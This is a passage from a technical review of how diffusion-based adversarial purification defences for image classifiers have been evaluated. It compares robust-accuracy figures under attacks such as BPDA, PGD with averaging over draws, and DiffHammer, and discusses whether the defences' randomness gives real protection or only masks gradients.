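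The simplest way to save memory is to leave the purifier out of the backward pass and treat it as returning its input unchanged. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the technique used in the attack on thermometer encoding. The approximation gives a poor gradient here. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA with averaging over draws, 11 points more than under AutoAttack with gradients computed through the purifier.

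For AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the internal values. Its memory use stays constant, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical error in solving the equations is small.

Gradient checkpointing avoids this error. It stores only the images between steps and recomputes each step's internal values when the backward pass reaches it. The gradient is exact, but each denoising step has to run forward a second time. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) also splits the chain into segments to save memory. It adds a loss on the partly denoised images, which worked better when spread over the whole chain than when applied only at the start or end.

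Exact gradients still take a lot of computation. For each image, PGD with 20 steps and 10 draws per gradient takes 20,000 denoising steps in the first forward passes alone, and AutoAttack's rand version takes up to 400,000. Liu and colleagues spent about seven days on eight graphics cards attacking 1,024 ImageNet images with 200 steps and 20 draws. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to use few images and draws. Nie and colleagues tested robustness on 512 images, so their estimates have a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

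### How the robustness figure fell

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reviewed how researchers were testing these defences and recommended PGD with exact gradients and averaging over draws. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, used the same approach with many draws and iterations. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) changed how the attack combines the draws. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in these evaluations. Lee and Kim's figure is as quoted in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025).

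| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients, 20 draws | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 1 draw | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.93% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with averaging | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with averaging, many draws and steps | 45.83% |
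| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer, 10 draws | 42.54% |

The evaluations used different test images and sometimes different classifiers, so differences of a few points mean little. The three rows from Liu and colleagues are easier to compare. Going from one draw to ten with the same number of steps lowered accuracy by 13 points, and a longer attack with more draws lowered it by another 7. Averaging clearly matters here, unlike for many of the random transformations that Gao and colleagues tested.

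The drop from 70.64% to 55.96% probably has at least two causes. Correcting how the rand version selects images accounted for about 6 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. Inexact gradients may explain part of the rest, although the two evaluations also differ in other ways.

Nie and colleagues listed a network of the same type, adversarially trained without extra data, at 65.24%. DiffPure seemed to be 5 points better than this network, but it is 16 points worse under Liu and colleagues' longest attack.

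### When the draws disagree

Averaging works best when one altered image can fool the model on most draws. Wang and colleagues argue that this is often not the case for purifiers, because fooling the model on different draws requires different changes to the image.

A small example shows how averaging can then make the attack fail. Suppose the attacker chooses one number r between −1 and 1. On 60% of draws, the loss peaks at r = 1 and the model fails if r is above 0.8. On the other 40%, the loss peaks at r = −1 and the model fails if r is below −0.8. If the loss falls with the squared distance from each peak, the average loss is highest at r = 0.2, where the model is right on every draw. An attacker who ignored the smaller group and chose r = 1 would fool the model on 60% of draws.

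DiffHammer estimates which draws a single altered image could defeat together and gives their gradients more weight. To save computation, it computes each draw's gradient only as far back as the purified image, combines these gradients, and sends the result back through the purifier for one representative draw. This avoids roughly a tenfold increase in running time, but it leaves DiffPure's accuracy under attack about 3.5 points higher than computing full gradients for every draw would.

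Wang and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images, with ten draws per evaluation and 150 iterations spread over three restarts. They report both the average accuracy over the ten draws and the share of images the model gets right on all ten.

| Attack on DiffPure | Average over 10 draws | Right on all 10 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack with the loss from *DiffAttack* | 57.60% | 33.79% |
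| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The last column gives the stricter score, which assumes the attacker can resubmit an image. Even without an attack, the model makes at least one mistake in ten tries on 23% of images, so the attack doesn't cause every failure in this column.

The absolute figures may be too low. In the published algorithm, DiffHammer scores an image with ten draws at every iteration and returns the lowest score without retesting on new draws. If the model were right 90% of the time at every iteration, the lowest of 150 such scores would average about 59%. The size of the error depends on whether the experiments followed the algorithm exactly. If the researchers scored all the attacks in the same way, the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the absolute figures.

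Nie and colleagues reported that purification also helped adversarially trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues mostly found the opposite. One adversarially trained network scored 60.0% alone, but at most 53.65% with DiffPure in front of it. The same caution about scoring applies to the 53.65% figure.

### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu and colleagues tested how much a purifier's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. They built a purifier like DiffPure from a smaller DDPM network and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. They then gave the attacker some or all of the noise the model would use to classify the altered image.

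| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The 2-point difference between the first two rows is small for a test on 1,024 images. Knowing the denoising noise helps the attacker more, and knowing all of the noise removes nearly two thirds of the purifier's robust accuracy. The classifier's robust accuracy is 0% without the purifier, so the purifier still provides some protection in the last row.

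Liu and colleagues also tested DDIM, a variant that adds noise at the start but none during denoising. An attacker who knew the initial noise could then remove almost all of the robustness. This is evidence against the explanation that the initial noise erases the attacker's changes. If it did, the changes would be gone whether or not the attacker knew the noise.

Liu and Wei fixed the noise in a separate experiment and got a similar result. Their DDPM purifier had a robust accuracy of 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% under PGD with averaging and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, accuracy fell from 59.0% under BPDA with averaging to 29.5% under BPDA with fixed noise and no averaging.

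Liu and colleagues mention that an attacker could know the noise in practice by learning the random number generator's seed. If the seed stays secret, the fixed-noise figure is only a diagnostic, as it was for diffusion features.

### Does the randomness protect the purifier?

Liu and colleagues argue that randomness gives real protection because no single direction of attack works for every draw of the noise. To test this, they limited the model to 128 sets of noise and gave the attacker all of them. They averaged the gradients over the 128 sets and measured the loss as they lengthened a single step in that direction to as much as 16/255. The loss rose only moderately, whereas a step designed for one known set of noise raised it sharply.

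The experiment shows that an attacker can know every possible draw and still fail to find a good common direction by averaging. It used only one gradient direction on 128 images, so it doesn't prove that a longer search would fail.

Liu and Wei measured the disagreement between draws by making perturbations for the same images under two different fixed sets of noise. The average correlation between them was only 0.08. If every pixel value moved up or down by the full ε, this would mean that two perturbations agreed on the direction for 54% of values, compared with 50% for unrelated ones. Perturbations made by averaging over draws had a higher correlation, 0.17, with the best attack they found for a fixed set of noise, which corresponds to 58% agreement.

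They conclude that EOT is a transfer attack. The attacker computes gradients on some random draws, but the model classifies the input using another, so the attacker's draws act as a substitute model. Perturbations made for one fixed set of noise left accuracy at 77.4% when tested on another. They regard the robustness that remains with fixed noise as genuine and the rest as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove.

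The low correlations support both sides. If pairs of perturbations have an average correlation of c, no single perturbation can have an average correlation above √c with them. For c = 0.08, this limit is about 0.3. Even with unlimited draws, an attack would therefore not find an image change that closely matched the best one for each draw, which fits the argument of Liu and colleagues.

However, the limit applies only to the perturbations that PGD found. Each draw may have many adversarial examples, and different draws may share some of them. The attack in *ADBM* makes DiffPure wrong more than half the time without access to the noise.

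EOT is still a suitable test when the model draws new noise for each answer, even if it is called a transfer attack. The attacker can't compute the gradient for a draw in advance, and the model's expected accuracy is an average over draws, so the attacker has to target that average. The label "gradient masking" fits better when the attacker knows the noise, or when an adversarial example that works across draws exists but the search is too weak to find it.

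Weak attacks explain much of the early evidence that randomness protects a model. When Nie and colleagues made DiffPure's random denoising deterministic, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They suggested that the deterministic version was more vulnerable because it had less randomness. Under stronger attacks, random denoising was only about 5 points better. In the main results of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was 47.27% with random denoising and 42.19% with deterministic denoising, and *ADBM* reported 45.83% and 41.21%. The networks differ, but most of the 31-point gap probably came from a weaker attack on the random version.

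The same problem arises when researchers try to strengthen a purifier by adding noise. Liu and colleagues added more random correction steps to DiffPure, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.26% to 85.25%. But more noise also makes each gradient less reliable, so with the number of draws unchanged, the attack could have become weaker even if the purifier was no more robust. The same concern applies to newer designs such as *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise.

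The two sides assume different attackers. Liu and colleagues claim that randomness protects against an attacker who doesn't know the noise and submits an image once. Liu and Wei measure genuine robustness against an attacker who knows all of the noise. The ten-draw test by Wang and colleagues assumes an attacker who doesn't know the noise but can keep trying. Under current attacks, this kind of purifier has about 41% to 49% accuracy against the first attacker, 17% to 24% against the second and 23% against the third. The first range is the least settled, because a better search could still lower it.

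### What the purifier does when the noise is fixed

Liu and Wei found that purification moves an altered image further from the original. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance from the original image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. The robustness that remains when the noise is known therefore needs an explanation other than purification bringing the image back towards the original.

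Most of this movement comes from the purifier's noise. The variance in the output due to the noise was about 170 times the variance due to small changes in the input. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise, the purifier moved all the images near the original in almost the same direction, and the differences between them shrank. They measure this with the compression rate,

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

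where $f_\xi$ is the purifier with fixed noise ξ, $x_0$ the original image and η a small random change. A rate of 0.25 means that the change is a quarter of its original length after purification.

| Denoising steps (DDPM) | Average compression rate | Robust accuracy, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

At 100 steps, purification shrinks a random change of 8 brightness levels to the equivalent of about 1.8. Liu and Wei measured how large a change the classifier could withstand around the purified images, then used the compression rate to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0%, compared with a measured 23.7%. For DDIM, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. The prediction was less accurate for a purifier that skipped the initial noise, where they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. One likely reason is that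 the rate describes random changes, while an attacker can look for changes that shrink less.

An attacker can also exploit the purifier itself. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that gradient attacks on a purified classifier effectively target the diffusion model, so that the purifier helps produce an image the classifier gets wrong.

One possible remedy is to train the purifier to resist such attacks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on images with adversarial perturbations mixed into the usual noise. DiffPure's accuracy under their longest attack rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. In a separate test on their own purifiers, fine-tuning also raised accuracy when the attacker knew the noise, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on keeping the noise secret.

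### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model as the classifier. Their method adds noise to the image, measures how well the model predicts that noise given each possible class, such as cat or dog, and picks the class with the lowest prediction error. Before this comparison, an optimisation step changes the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model. They reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

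Wang and colleagues later attacked the optimisation step when it was used only to purify inputs to an ordinary classifier. DiffHammer reduced average accuracy from 87.77% to 16.15%, and even PGD reduced it to 17.99%, so the step provides little protection by itself. Their test left out the comparison between classes, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 75.67% for the complete diffusion classifier.
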